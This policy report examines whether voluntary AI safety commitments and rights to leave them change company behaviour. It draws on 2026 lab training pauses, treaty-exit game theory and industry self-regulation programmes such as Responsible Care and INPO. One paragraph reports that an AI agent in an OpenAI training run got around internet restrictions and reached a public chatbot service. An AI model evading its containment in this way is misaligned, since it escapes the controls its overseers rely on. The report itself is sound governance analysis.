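The pause had real drawbacks for OpenAI. The company estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The pause also came at a bad time. Investors were reportedly disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% between the first and second quarters, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

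The same article reports some doubts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, so customers would not notice any effect for a while. Some commenters thought the announcement was marketing. Others worried that AI companies would start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders could not tell the difference. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but the objection applies to any pause that only the company can verify.

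OpenAI's second pause was broader. An AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and using tools with its most capable models. It later said the pause lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October. The pause was triggered by a containment failure rather than a capability threshold, so it is a better example than the August pause of a company stopping without having promised to.

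### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's delay was longer, and Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it. On 30 November, he announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

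Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The models it already sold were unaffected.

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had deleted its pledge to pause and kept only narrow duties to delay. Amodei described the company's recent steps as unilateral, but they were also part of a campaign for a federal law. He presented them as showing that Anthropic believed in the principles he wanted Congress to impose on every frontier developer. A company can therefore have a strategic reason to restrain itself without any promise, if its example makes a law more likely and the law would slow its rivals too.

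Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay will put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

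The two assessments are compatible. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, so much of the work that leads to more capable models continued. The company could lose valuable weeks against its competitors while barely delaying the date when someone builds a dangerous model. The estimate also covers only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the postponement could reduce risk more than a delay of two or three days would on its own.

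Anthropic also announced that after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later models. This measure sounds smaller but could matter more. Lifland estimates that if the policy lasted throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

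This benefit depends on Anthropic continuing to wait when it has the most to lose by waiting, and the company has described the waiting period as an experiment. A promise would add more here than it would have added to the training delay. Anthropic could delay one run with one decision, but it would have to decide to wait again after every new model, each time leaving a more useful research tool unused.

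### What the pauses say about promises

OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay show that a company can restrain itself at some cost without a clear promise to do so. Promises may still affect what companies do, just as pension plans can help people save even though some people save without one.

For 29 months, Anthropic had a pledge to pause, and it is not known to have paused training under it. Nine months after dropping the pledge, it delayed a major run. This does not show that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more careful, because by November its models were far more capable, public concern about AI was greater, and OpenAI had already paused twice.

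Earlier promises may also have contributed indirectly to these decisions, even where a pause appeared voluntary. OpenAI could recognise the possible danger from Astra because, under its framework, it had defined a Critical threshold and had people testing for it. A company without such a framework might have had the same model and not known there was a reason to stop.

The public knows only about the pauses that companies announced. A company might have held back a model without saying so, or found the same warning signs as OpenAI and carried on, and neither case would appear in the evidence.

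### What would show an effect

The most practical improvement would be to measure change instead of comparing final scores. Wang and colleagues have published their sources and search scripts, so another team could apply the same 30 questions to archived documents from before July 2023 and see which practices were new. The team could do the same for developers that never signed, such as xAI. If the signers improved much more than similar companies that did not sign, that would be evidence that signing mattered, though not conclusive evidence, because a company already planning to improve might be more willing to sign.

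A comparison within each company would avoid part of this problem. The White House commitment on marking AI-generated content covers audio and images but not text. If the promise had an effect, a company should make more progress on marking audio and images than on marking text. The test is imperfect because text may be harder to mark, but it would hold constant the company's size, wealth and general attitude to safety.

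Rollbacks offer another way to test whether promises affect what companies do. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, its actual protection against sophisticated insiders may have weakened, stayed the same or even improved. If protection tends to weaken after a company drops a promise, the promise probably had some effect. Someone with access to the company's systems would have to check the protection before and after the change.

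The most informative evidence would come from cases where keeping a promise is expensive. Suppose Alder and Birch both discover that a nearly finished model can break into well-defended computer systems, and only Alder has promised to halt at that point. If Alder stops and Birch does not, and the same happens in several similar pairs of companies, the promise is a likely explanation. With so few frontier developers, collecting enough cases could take years. Researchers would also need to know which companies found the danger and kept going, and those companies have little reason to reveal it.

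Any of these comparisons could still miss a promise's effect on other companies. If one company's promise leads its rivals to adopt the same practice, as Anthropic's first framework may have done, the difference between companies that promised and companies that did not will shrink. The comparison will then understate the promise's effect, especially if many rivals followed.

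## In theory, does a right to leave make a commitment stronger or weaker?

A right to leave makes it easier for a company to join a commitment and can affect how much it promises, but it also makes it easier to leave when keeping the promise becomes expensive. Economists and political scientists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in treaties because, as with voluntary AI commitments, no court can reliably enforce them.

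### The case for tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument against keeping one's options open. A bargainer can gain by visibly and permanently giving up some freedom, because the other side then has to plan around something it cannot change. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled concluding in graduate school that, in bargaining, "weakness is often strength" and freedom may be only the "freedom to capitulate". For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight.

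Suppose Alder offers to halt work on a dangerous model if Birch halts too. If Alder can resume whenever it likes, Birch may suspect that Alder will do so once Birch has lost ground. Birch would have much better reason to accept if Alder could not resume.

This supports the critics of exit rights, but only for some promises. Schelling's bargainer gains because the commitment changes what the other side does. If Alder binds itself to halt no matter what Birch does, Birch can carry on and take the lead. To influence Birch, Alder has to make a binding promise that depends on what Birch does. An unconditional promise can still protect Alder from its own later temptations, which was the point of comparing Anthropic's pledge to Odysseus at the mast.

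Governments usually leave themselves a way out of international agreements. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, studied a random sample of these agreements and found that 70% let members withdraw and 19% contain an escape clause, which lets a member suspend its obligations without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6% of the sample, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. The opening chapter of the same book, *(Re)discovering the continent*, adds that the typical agreement runs for a limited time, which is hard to reconcile with the view that states become credible by giving up their freedom to change course.

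### What keeps a member in

Suppose Alder belongs to a pact whose members delay each release until outside testers have finished. This year, Alder could gain *g* by skipping the tests. The other members would notice with probability *q*. If they did, Alder would pay an exit cost *k*, which covers all its losses from leaving, such as fines or the loss of customers, staff or contracts. The pact would also collapse, and Alder would lose *L* in every later year because its rivals would no longer wait for tests before releasing.

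Alder cares less about later years than about this one. It gives next year a weight *d* between 0 and 1, the year after that *d*², and so on. Its losses from the collapse therefore add up to *dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* + …, which equals *dL*/(1 − *d*). Alder stays if

*g* ≤ *q*[*k* + *dL*/(1 − *d*)].

A member stays if its gain from leaving is no larger than the chance that others would notice multiplied by the loss it would suffer if they did.

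Let *g* = 10, *L* = 2, *d* = 0.8 and *k* = 4. Alder would lose 1.6 next year from the collapse, 1.28 the year after, and 8 in total. The exit cost raises this total to 12. If the others are certain to notice, Alder would lose 12 to gain 10, so it stays. If they have an even chance of noticing, its expected loss is 6, so it leaves quietly. Alder stays only if the chance of detection is at least five in six. At an even chance, the exit cost would have to triple, from 4 to 12, for Alder to stay.

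The part of the formula about future losses comes from the theory of repeated games. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) starts with two governments that keep their tariffs low until one cheats, after which both punish each other forever. This works only if the largest temptation to cheat is smaller than the value of the future cooperation that cheating would destroy. The formula reduces to this condition when detection is certain and there is no exit cost. Alder would fail it, because its temptation of 10 is larger than its future loss of 8, so in the example Alder keeps its commitment only because of the exit cost.

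A company that makes a promise on its own has no pact to lose, so *L* is close to zero and the condition becomes *g* ≤ *qk*. With the same numbers, Alder would drop the promise even if everyone were certain to notice, because it would gain 10 and lose 4. Whether a company keeps its own safety framework therefore depends almost entirely on the exit cost and the chance that someone notices the change. The exception is when rivals have copied the framework and would weaken their own versions in response, as Williams and Freund feared after Anthropic dropped its pledge.

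### Leaving openly and leaving quietly

The formula treats leaving and cheating as the same act. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, criticises international relations scholarship for the same habit. A state that uses a treaty's withdrawal clause acts publicly and lawfully, so the other members cannot impose the treaty's penalties on it, whereas cheating is illegal and often hidden. Helfer asks why any government would announce its exit if it could cheat in secret. Part of the answer is that announcing is safer than being caught cheating.

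Suppose, in the example, that Alder loses 1 if it withdraws openly, because it has followed the rules, and 15 if it is caught cheating. In either case the pact collapses and Alder loses another 8. Leaving openly brings a gain of 10 and a total loss of 9, so Alder leaves. Cheating, with an even chance of detection, has an expected loss of 11.5 and is not worth it.

If open withdrawal had carried a penalty of 4, Alder would have stayed, because neither way of leaving would have made it better off. An easy and respectable exit can therefore lead members to leave openly rather than secretly, but some members who would otherwise have kept their word will also leave.

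States seem to lose some cooperation when they openly withdraw from a treaty. Averell Schmidt, using all treaties registered with the United Nations, found that a treaty's members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with a state in the seven years after it left. A government under strong pressure might still accept that loss. Helfer expects withdrawal to damage a state's reputation less when circumstances have changed unexpectedly than when the state is only seeking a better deal.

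### Would the other members really give up?

In the example, two-thirds of Alder's loss comes from the collapse of the pact, but the other members may prefer to continue without Alder. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, requires that a threat be one the remaining members would want to carry out even if they could meet again and reconsider.

In a small version of Barrett's model, the other companies' freedom to stop cooperating deters any one company from leaving. Suppose restraint costs each company 10 and is worth 4 to every company in the industry, including the one that shows it. If all three companies in an industry cooperate, each gains 2 (three times 4, minus 10). If one leaves, the other two would each lose 2 by continuing, so they stop. A company that foresees this stays, because leaving would reduce its gain from 2 to 0.

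In an industry of ten companies, each gains 30 if all cooperate. If one leaves, the other nine still gain 26 each by continuing to cooperate and would get nothing if they stopped, so they continue. The company that left gains 36 from their restraint without restraining itself. It is better off outside, and so is any other company that expects the rest to stay.

Barrett found that, in general, full cooperation among many members can hold only when they gain little from it. Members of the industry of ten gain much more, so nobody would believe a threat to end the pact. In an earlier paper, Barrett (1994) likewise found that environmental agreements can do little when many countries share the resource and no third party can enforce the terms.

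Other economists dispute how general this is. Karp and Simon (2012) trace the pessimism to the formulas that earlier papers assumed, and identify conditions under which a large group can stay together even when the potential gains are large. Karp (2018) notes that patient countries may also stay in a big agreement if they believe that leaving would cause most members to leave too, but adds that such a response may be implausible.

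The small number of frontier developers is an advantage here. One leading company leaving a pact of five is more likely to end it than one country leaving a pact of two hundred. Companies, unlike states, can also rely on courts, which Barrett points out can enforce a contract between firms wherever the cooperation is legal. Barrett therefore warns against applying the results about states to other settings without care.

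Barrett also finds that a pact strong enough to stop members from withdrawing needs no extra penalty for cheating, because cheating can harm the other members no more than withdrawing can. This assumes the others can see the cheating. When *q* is low, a company that would never withdraw may still cheat.

### Why a company joins at all

Suppose a proposed promise has an 80% chance of turning out well for Alder, perhaps because customers trust the company more, and a 20% chance of turning out badly. Alder gains 3 in the good case and loses 20 in the bad one. If Alder can never leave, the promise has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6, and Alder refuses. If Alder can leave in the bad case, losing 6 instead of 20, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = +1.2, and Alder signs.

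Helfer describes exit clauses as an insurance policy against agreements that disappoint. They should lead more states to join and may let negotiators agree on more demanding terms. But direct evidence for this is scarce, and *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) notes that little is known about whether withdrawal clauses bring in more signatories.

The exit cost can also be too high or too low. In the example, an exit cost above 12 makes the expected value of joining negative again, so Alder stays out. Now suppose that even in good years Alder can sometimes gain 5 by breaking the promise. If it has no pact to lose and the exit cost is only 3, it will leave the first time this happens. An exit cost between 5 and 12 would let Alder join and keep it from leaving for a gain of 5. If the gain were 15, no exit cost could do both, and the promise would have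 to require less of Alder or benefit it more.

Easy exit can also weaken an agreement before anyone leaves. Helfer notes that members have less reason to invest in keeping an agreement if they fear their partners may soon quit. A developer might put off building an expensive testing programme if it expected its rivals to abandon theirs within a year.

This arithmetic covers only Alder's gains and losses. In the bad case, the promised safety test might have turned out to be useless and very slow, so the public loses nothing when Alder leaves. Or Alder might have built a dangerous model that would be profitable to release, and the promise forbids releasing it. Alder's figures could be the same either way, but with the dangerous model, the right to leave removes the promise in the situation the public wanted it for.

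A right to leave that applied only when a promise had proved mistaken would satisfy both defenders and critics of voluntary commitments. But under most AI commitments, the company itself would judge whether its promise had been a mistake.

### Easy promises and deep ones

A company can also avoid ever needing to leave by promising very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, raised this possibility in reply to scholars who had found that states keep most of their treaties without much enforcement.

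They illustrate it with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district without cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that orchestras with less practice choose easier music. Similarly, governments may keep their treaties because they sign only the ones they can easily keep.

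Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it makes its members depart from what they would have done without it. The 1972 American-Soviet interim agreement on missiles was shallow because it froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. An AI company's promise to describe what its models can do is also shallow by this measure.

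Deeper agreements need heavier penalties because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. Downs and colleagues give the example of two states whose tariffs would be 100% without a treaty. To enforce a 5% cut, each must be ready to punish cheating for two periods. Even the threat of endless punishment supports a cut of no more than 37.19%, and states that can only threaten milder punishment must accept a smaller cut.

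The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War are counterexamples, because they were deep and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that Soviet politics were changing so much that earlier Soviet weapons plans are a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. That may be right, but it also makes their theory harder to refute, since nobody can observe what would have happened.

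The scholars they were answering, whom they call the managerial school, blame most failures to comply on unclear wording, lack of capacity or unexpected change. These scholars think members need help and better information more than penalties. Their account partly fits some AI disputes, including the one over the ambiguous row in OpenAI's framework. But a company that benefits from an ambiguity has less reason to remove it, so unclear wording and self-interest can both contribute to a failure to comply.

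Depth also conflicts with participation. Fewer companies will join a pact that asks for large changes, so organisers who want everyone to join may have to ask for little. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that agreements tend to be either narrow, deep and long-lived or broad, shallow and short-lived.

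A long list of signatories is weak evidence that a pact is strong, and it may even be a bad sign. According to *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025), treaties that began with overwhelming consensus are often more prone to withdrawal than contested ones.

An exit right can ease this trade-off. Some companies that would refuse a deep, permanent promise might accept it if they could leave. But if leaving has almost no consequences, even a deep promise will do little to change members' behavior, because they will follow it only in years when compliance is easy.

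### A way out that leads back in

Rosendorff and Milner mainly study escape clauses, a middle option between staying in an agreement and leaving it. A government that uses one suspends its promise for a while, pays a penalty, and then returns. In their model, political pressure to protect domestic industry rises and falls unpredictably, and other governments tolerate a suspension because they may need one themselves.

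Suppose future cooperation is worth 8 to Alder and the penalty for using the clause is 4. In a year when breaking the promise would gain Alder 3, Alder keeps it. In a year when breaking it would gain Alder 10, Alder uses the clause, accepts the penalty and returns to the pact the next year. If the penalty were 9, Alder would abandon the pact for good in that year, because the penalty would exceed the value of future cooperation. If the penalty were 1, Alder would use the clause whenever the promise became even slightly inconvenient. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that the penalty should be moderate, and that an agreement with such a clause can be at least as good for every member as one without it.

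A government pays the penalty openly to preserve its reputation, so nobody has to collect it by force. The institution only has to confirm the payment to the other members. If a government suspends its promise without paying, the other members treat that as cheating.

The penalty can be a wait as well as a payment. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) considers limits on how soon a government may use the clause again, which discourage it from using the clause for a minor problem. A notice period imposes a similar wait on permanent exit. Huikuri (2023) points out that the Paris Agreement's rules on leaving delayed the first American withdrawal so long that the United States was out for only 107 days before a new president rejoined. Helfer's lecture *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*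 (2019) cites Koremenos's finding that notice periods tend to be longer in treaties whose members have more reason to cheat.

OpenAI's competitor clause lacks one part of this design, a duty to restore the old safeguards. In the model, the other parties tolerate a suspension because the party that suspends its commitment later returns to it.

### The threat to leave as a source of influence

A right to leave can affect a pact even if nobody uses it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman distinguished between leaving a declining organisation and staying to argue for change, which he called voice. Loyal members put off leaving, and their complaints have more force because they might still leave.

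Easy exit can also remove the people most able to achieve reform. Lowenstein (2025), in *Roger Lowenstein on Albert O. Hirschman and Exit Voice and Loyalty*, retells the example of a declining public school. Affluent families move their children to private schools, leaving the other parents to press for improvement without some of their most influential allies. If the most careful developer left an industry body in protest over its low standards, the remaining members would face less pressure to raise them.

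Leaders can benefit when their critics leave. Wikiwand's article on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* quotes Hirschman's remark that Latin American rulers long encouraged their critics to go into voluntary exile. Similarly, a company may find it easier to relax a safety promise once the employees who would have objected have resigned. But Hirschman later accepted that exit does not always weaken protest. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, for example, drew public attention to an unsuccessful internal complaint about computing power.

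Governments have used withdrawal to put pressure on international organisations. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to make them change their behaviour, and later rejoined both. It had this influence because both organisations needed its money and support. A leading AI developer would have similar influence in a pact, but the other members could ignore a minor developer's departure. The leading developer could also use its influence against safety, by threatening to leave unless the others weakened the rules.

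The best members of a pact may not be the first to leave. Helfer describes an experiment in which John Orbell and colleagues let players in a cooperation game take a fixed payment and quit. The researchers expected cooperative players to leave in greater numbers because they were earning less, but the uncooperative players did, which the researchers attributed to the cooperators having some concern for the group. If companies behaved this way, a right to leave would rid a pact of its least reliable members. But companies have shareholders and competitors, and may care less about the group than laboratory volunteers do.

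### Where a race breaks the assumptions

The staying condition assumes that Alder gains once from leaving, that conditions afterwards stay much the same, and that the same companies meet year after year. It also assumes that Alder acts as a single decision-maker that can estimate its gains and losses. A race to build much more capable AI could violate all of these assumptions.

Short horizons weaken the threat of future losses. If Alder gives next year a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8, its loss from the pact's collapse falls from 8 to 2. Its total loss is then 6, so it leaves even if the others are certain to notice. Alder might give next year a low weight because it is impatient, or because it believes there is a good chance the race will be over by then, with no pact left to protect.

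The problem would be worse if skipping the tests might put Alder permanently ahead. In that case, *g* could be many times 10, and Alder would have less to fear afterwards, because a company that has won does not need its rivals' restraint and may not need its reputation. Raising *k* does little good if Alder expects that nobody will be able to impose it. The escape clause fails for the same reason. Rosendorff and Milner show that a low enough penalty can preserve cooperation even among governments that care little about the future, but they assume that the suspension is temporary, and one that settles the race would be permanent.

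Fear of a catastrophe makes leaving less tempting. If Alder believes that an untested model might cause one, it has less to gain from skipping the tests than the commercial benefit alone, because it would suffer too. Two companies in the same pact could therefore face very different temptations because they disagree about the risk. The company that sees the least danger has the most reason to leave, and its departure raises the pressure on the others.

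Having few players makes it easier for each company to watch the others and more likely that one departure would end the pact. It also means a company outside the pact could take the lead alone, which cannot happen in Barrett's model because its players are identical and none can win.

### Predictions that evidence can test

These models were built for states, and their numbers here are illustrative, but they do imply patterns that could turn out to be absent.

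| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Companies leave quietly more often than openly, above all where outsiders cannot check | Hidden promises last as well as visible ones |
| Pacts with easy exit attract more members than similar pacts without it | Membership is no larger when leaving is easy |
| Members keep shallow promises without penalties but break deep ones | Members keep costly promises for years although leaving would cost them nothing |
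| Pacts with a moderate exit cost keep more of their members to their word than pacts with free exit | Exit cost makes no difference to conduct |
| Promises weaken as companies come to expect a decisive lead soon | Companies keep or tighten them as the race gets closer |

Testing the third prediction requires measuring the depth of commitments as well as compliance, because counting only kept promises would repeat the school board member's mistake.

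The timing of exits could help settle the dispute between critics and defenders. If companies mostly leave because they learn that a safeguard does not work, exits should follow new evidence about the safeguard, and companies should often replace it with a better one. If they leave because the promise has become burdensome, exits should cluster around product launches and rivals' advances, regardless of the evidence. The two reasons can coincide, because a company often learns that a safeguard is burdensome and imperfect at the same time. The clearest cases would therefore be safeguards that proved useless but were easy to keep, and safeguards that proved effective but burdensome.

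## What happened in older voluntary programmes that members could leave?

Members of older voluntary programmes had years to join, fall short or leave, so their records are a rough test of these predictions. The five programmes in the table had very different exit rules and sanctions. The test depends on who left each programme, whether leaving harmed them, and whether those who stayed behaved better.

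| Programme | Members | How a member leaves | What a member faces if it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | US chemical companies | Resigns from the trade association | Offers of help, and a threat of expulsion |
| ISO 14001 | Individual sites in any industry | Lets its certificate lapse | Annual audits, with few other sanctions |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | US nuclear plant operators | Resigns, at the risk of losing insurance | A poor grade, pressure from other chief executives, possible referral to the regulator |
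| EU Code of Practice on Disinformation | Online platforms, advertisers and others | Tells the European Commission | Public criticism, until a law applied as well |
| Paris Agreement | Countries | Gives a year's notice, but not in its first three years | No penalty |

### Responsible Care, where members graded themselves

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% in the 1980s. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to repair its reputation alone.

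Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had a policy of expelling persistent offenders but had never expelled anyone under the programme.

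King and Lenox used the government's register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Members tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than expected.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the rest of the industry sped up while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to companies outside it.

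Few companies joined or left during the study, so it offers little evidence about exit. The companies that left looked much like those that stayed, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies left to escape the reputation of dirty ones. Companies that joined late or left early did not significantly change their performance afterwards. When King and Lenox relied only on these changes in membership, comparing each company with its own earlier record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They did not measure whether companies lost business by leaving.

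Simply comparing members with non-members can also mislead, because companies chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, partly addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. In their example, Dow Chemical might join because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure would not directly change pollution at its Louisiana plant, so pollution there is a fairer test of membership's effect.

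A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership of a voluntary programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Over the same period, plants in general cut their pollution by about 4% a year.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the research, found no average improvement among members, and found a 7–9% increase in pollution in only some versions of its model. In the unadjusted figures, members' air pollution per employee fell faster than non-members' in the 1990s, by 11.8% a year compared with 2.6%. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the statistical adjustment works. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

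The same two researchers reached a much more favourable result about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, still worth an estimated $180 million a year across the industry.

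Self-interest could explain why the same companies did better on accidents than on pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, the programme helped members do what they already had reason to do, perhaps by spreading good methods, but could not make them act against their own interests to benefit others. That fits the prediction that, without penalties, members keep shallow promises but break deep ones.

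### What compulsory outside checks changed

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Auditors certified that a company had a suitable system for managing its risks but did not set a limit on its emissions.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants, before and after the programme introduced third-party certification, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies covered 1996 to 2010.

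Andrew King was more hopeful in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he says the industry responded constructively to the 2000 study by introducing outside verification and a system for disciplining members. He also cites newer research in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research only uses data up to 2001, before certification became compulsory, so it cannot show that certification worked.

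Under AI companies' safety frameworks, as under Responsible Care, each company largely decides what it has to achieve. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedure even if that procedure allowed a dangerous release. The accident results suggest that AI companies may be more willing to keep promises that protect their own systems, such as guarding model weights, than promises that mainly benefit the public.

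Researchers could discover Responsible Care's weaknesses only because a law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. No similar law makes AI companies report the dangers of their models, which is one reason their compliance scores depend so heavily on what they choose to publish.

### ISO 14001, where auditors return every year

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To be certified, a site must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them, and plan how to correct problems. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site in the early years. Like Responsible Care, the standard does not set limits on how much a site can pollute.

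Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), tested whether certified sites obeyed the law better. They examined 3,709 US sites, 151 of them certified, and counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when each was violating clean air rules. After adjusting for each site's earlier record and for the kinds of site that seek certification, they estimated that certification reduced the share of time a site spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

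Most of that estimate comes from the adjustment. Before adjustment, certified sites were in violation 11.4% of the time and other sites 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. The adjustment may well be right, since sites with middling records were the most likely to join, but the headline figure is less certain than it looks.

*Covenants with weak swords* (2005), a companion study of more than 3,000 sites by Potoski and Prakash, also found that certified sites cut their emissions more than others did. They suspect that the outside audits made the difference, because an auditor can catch a member that adopts the standard only on paper. Evidence from Responsible Care after 2005 counts against this, because adding audits to that existing programme had no clear effect.

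King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, examined the effect of having an environmental management system separately from the effect of having it certified. Sites with a system improved, but the researchers found no significant evidence that certification led to further improvement. They caution that most sites had been certified too briefly for a firm conclusion.

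Certified sites also tended to perform worse than others in their industry. They were more likely to have distant or foreign customers, who could not easily see what a supplier was doing. A certificate was therefore evidence that a site was making an effort, but not that it was cleaner than its competitors. Someone choosing between AI developers could similarly misread a safety certificate as evidence that a developer is safer than its competitors.

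There is little evidence about sites that gave up ISO 14001, but researchers have studied companies that lost certificates for ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management. Of the roughly 330,000 companies that face renewal each year, about 60,000 (18%) lose their certificates, according to *Factors influencing firm propensity for ISO 9001 withdrawal* (2021). *The financial impact of a withdrawn ISO 9001 certificate* compared companies that lost their certificates with similar ones that kept them and found no significant difference in profitability or sales growth.

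The companies that left therefore seem to have lost little by leaving. The others might have lost a lot, since a company whose customers insist on a certificate has a strong reason to renew it. In AI, too, the losses from leaving could differ greatly between a company that sells to banks and governments and one that sells mostly to the public.

The certified sites in Potoski and Prakash's study already had to obey clean air rules, and government inspectors could check whether they did. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work under weaker laws. An AI company that joined an audited programme might have no comparable legal duty on the same subject, in which case the study is weak evidence of how the company would behave.

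### The nuclear operators who were "hostages" of one another

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", one chief executive told the others at the time. Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this idea and describes the institute's success as surprising.

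INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other companies to inspect every US reactor about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Each plant receives a numerical grade. The reports are confidential, but chief executives have to account for their results to one another. An industry executive who had watched these exchanges for years said that the chief executives "are really challenged by their peers" (Claims Journal, 2010).

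A company that does not respond faces increasing pressure. According to presentation slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, INPO can take a problem to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to changes of leadership or the shutdown of a plant. Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years. Senior executives could have weakened INPO, but after reviewing the arrangement they gave it more power.

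Plants also have a financial reason to stay in INPO. James Ellis, who ran INPO, lists insurance rates among the reasons it works. The blogger Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He says a federal liability law had made the plants insurers of one another, which gave each a direct financial interest in the others' safety.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, can act when peer pressure fails. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its private assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. They think the commission's backing may explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

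Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This suggests that leaving would have serious consequences for a company. It also makes INPO's effect hard to measure, because there are no US operators outside it to compare with its members.

The industry's performance improved. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that American plants produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. The United States had no major accident after Three Mile Island. But output began rising before INPO existed, output measures reliability better than safety, and government regulation also changed after the accident. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

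Taylor and Wolak give two reasons why nuclear companies had an unusual incentive to cooperate. Other power stations can replace nuclear ones, so a single accident could lead the public to demand the closure of every reactor. Regulators also controlled the plants' revenues, which limited how much a company could gain by taking risks. In terms of the staying condition, the temptation to leave was small and the possible loss very large.

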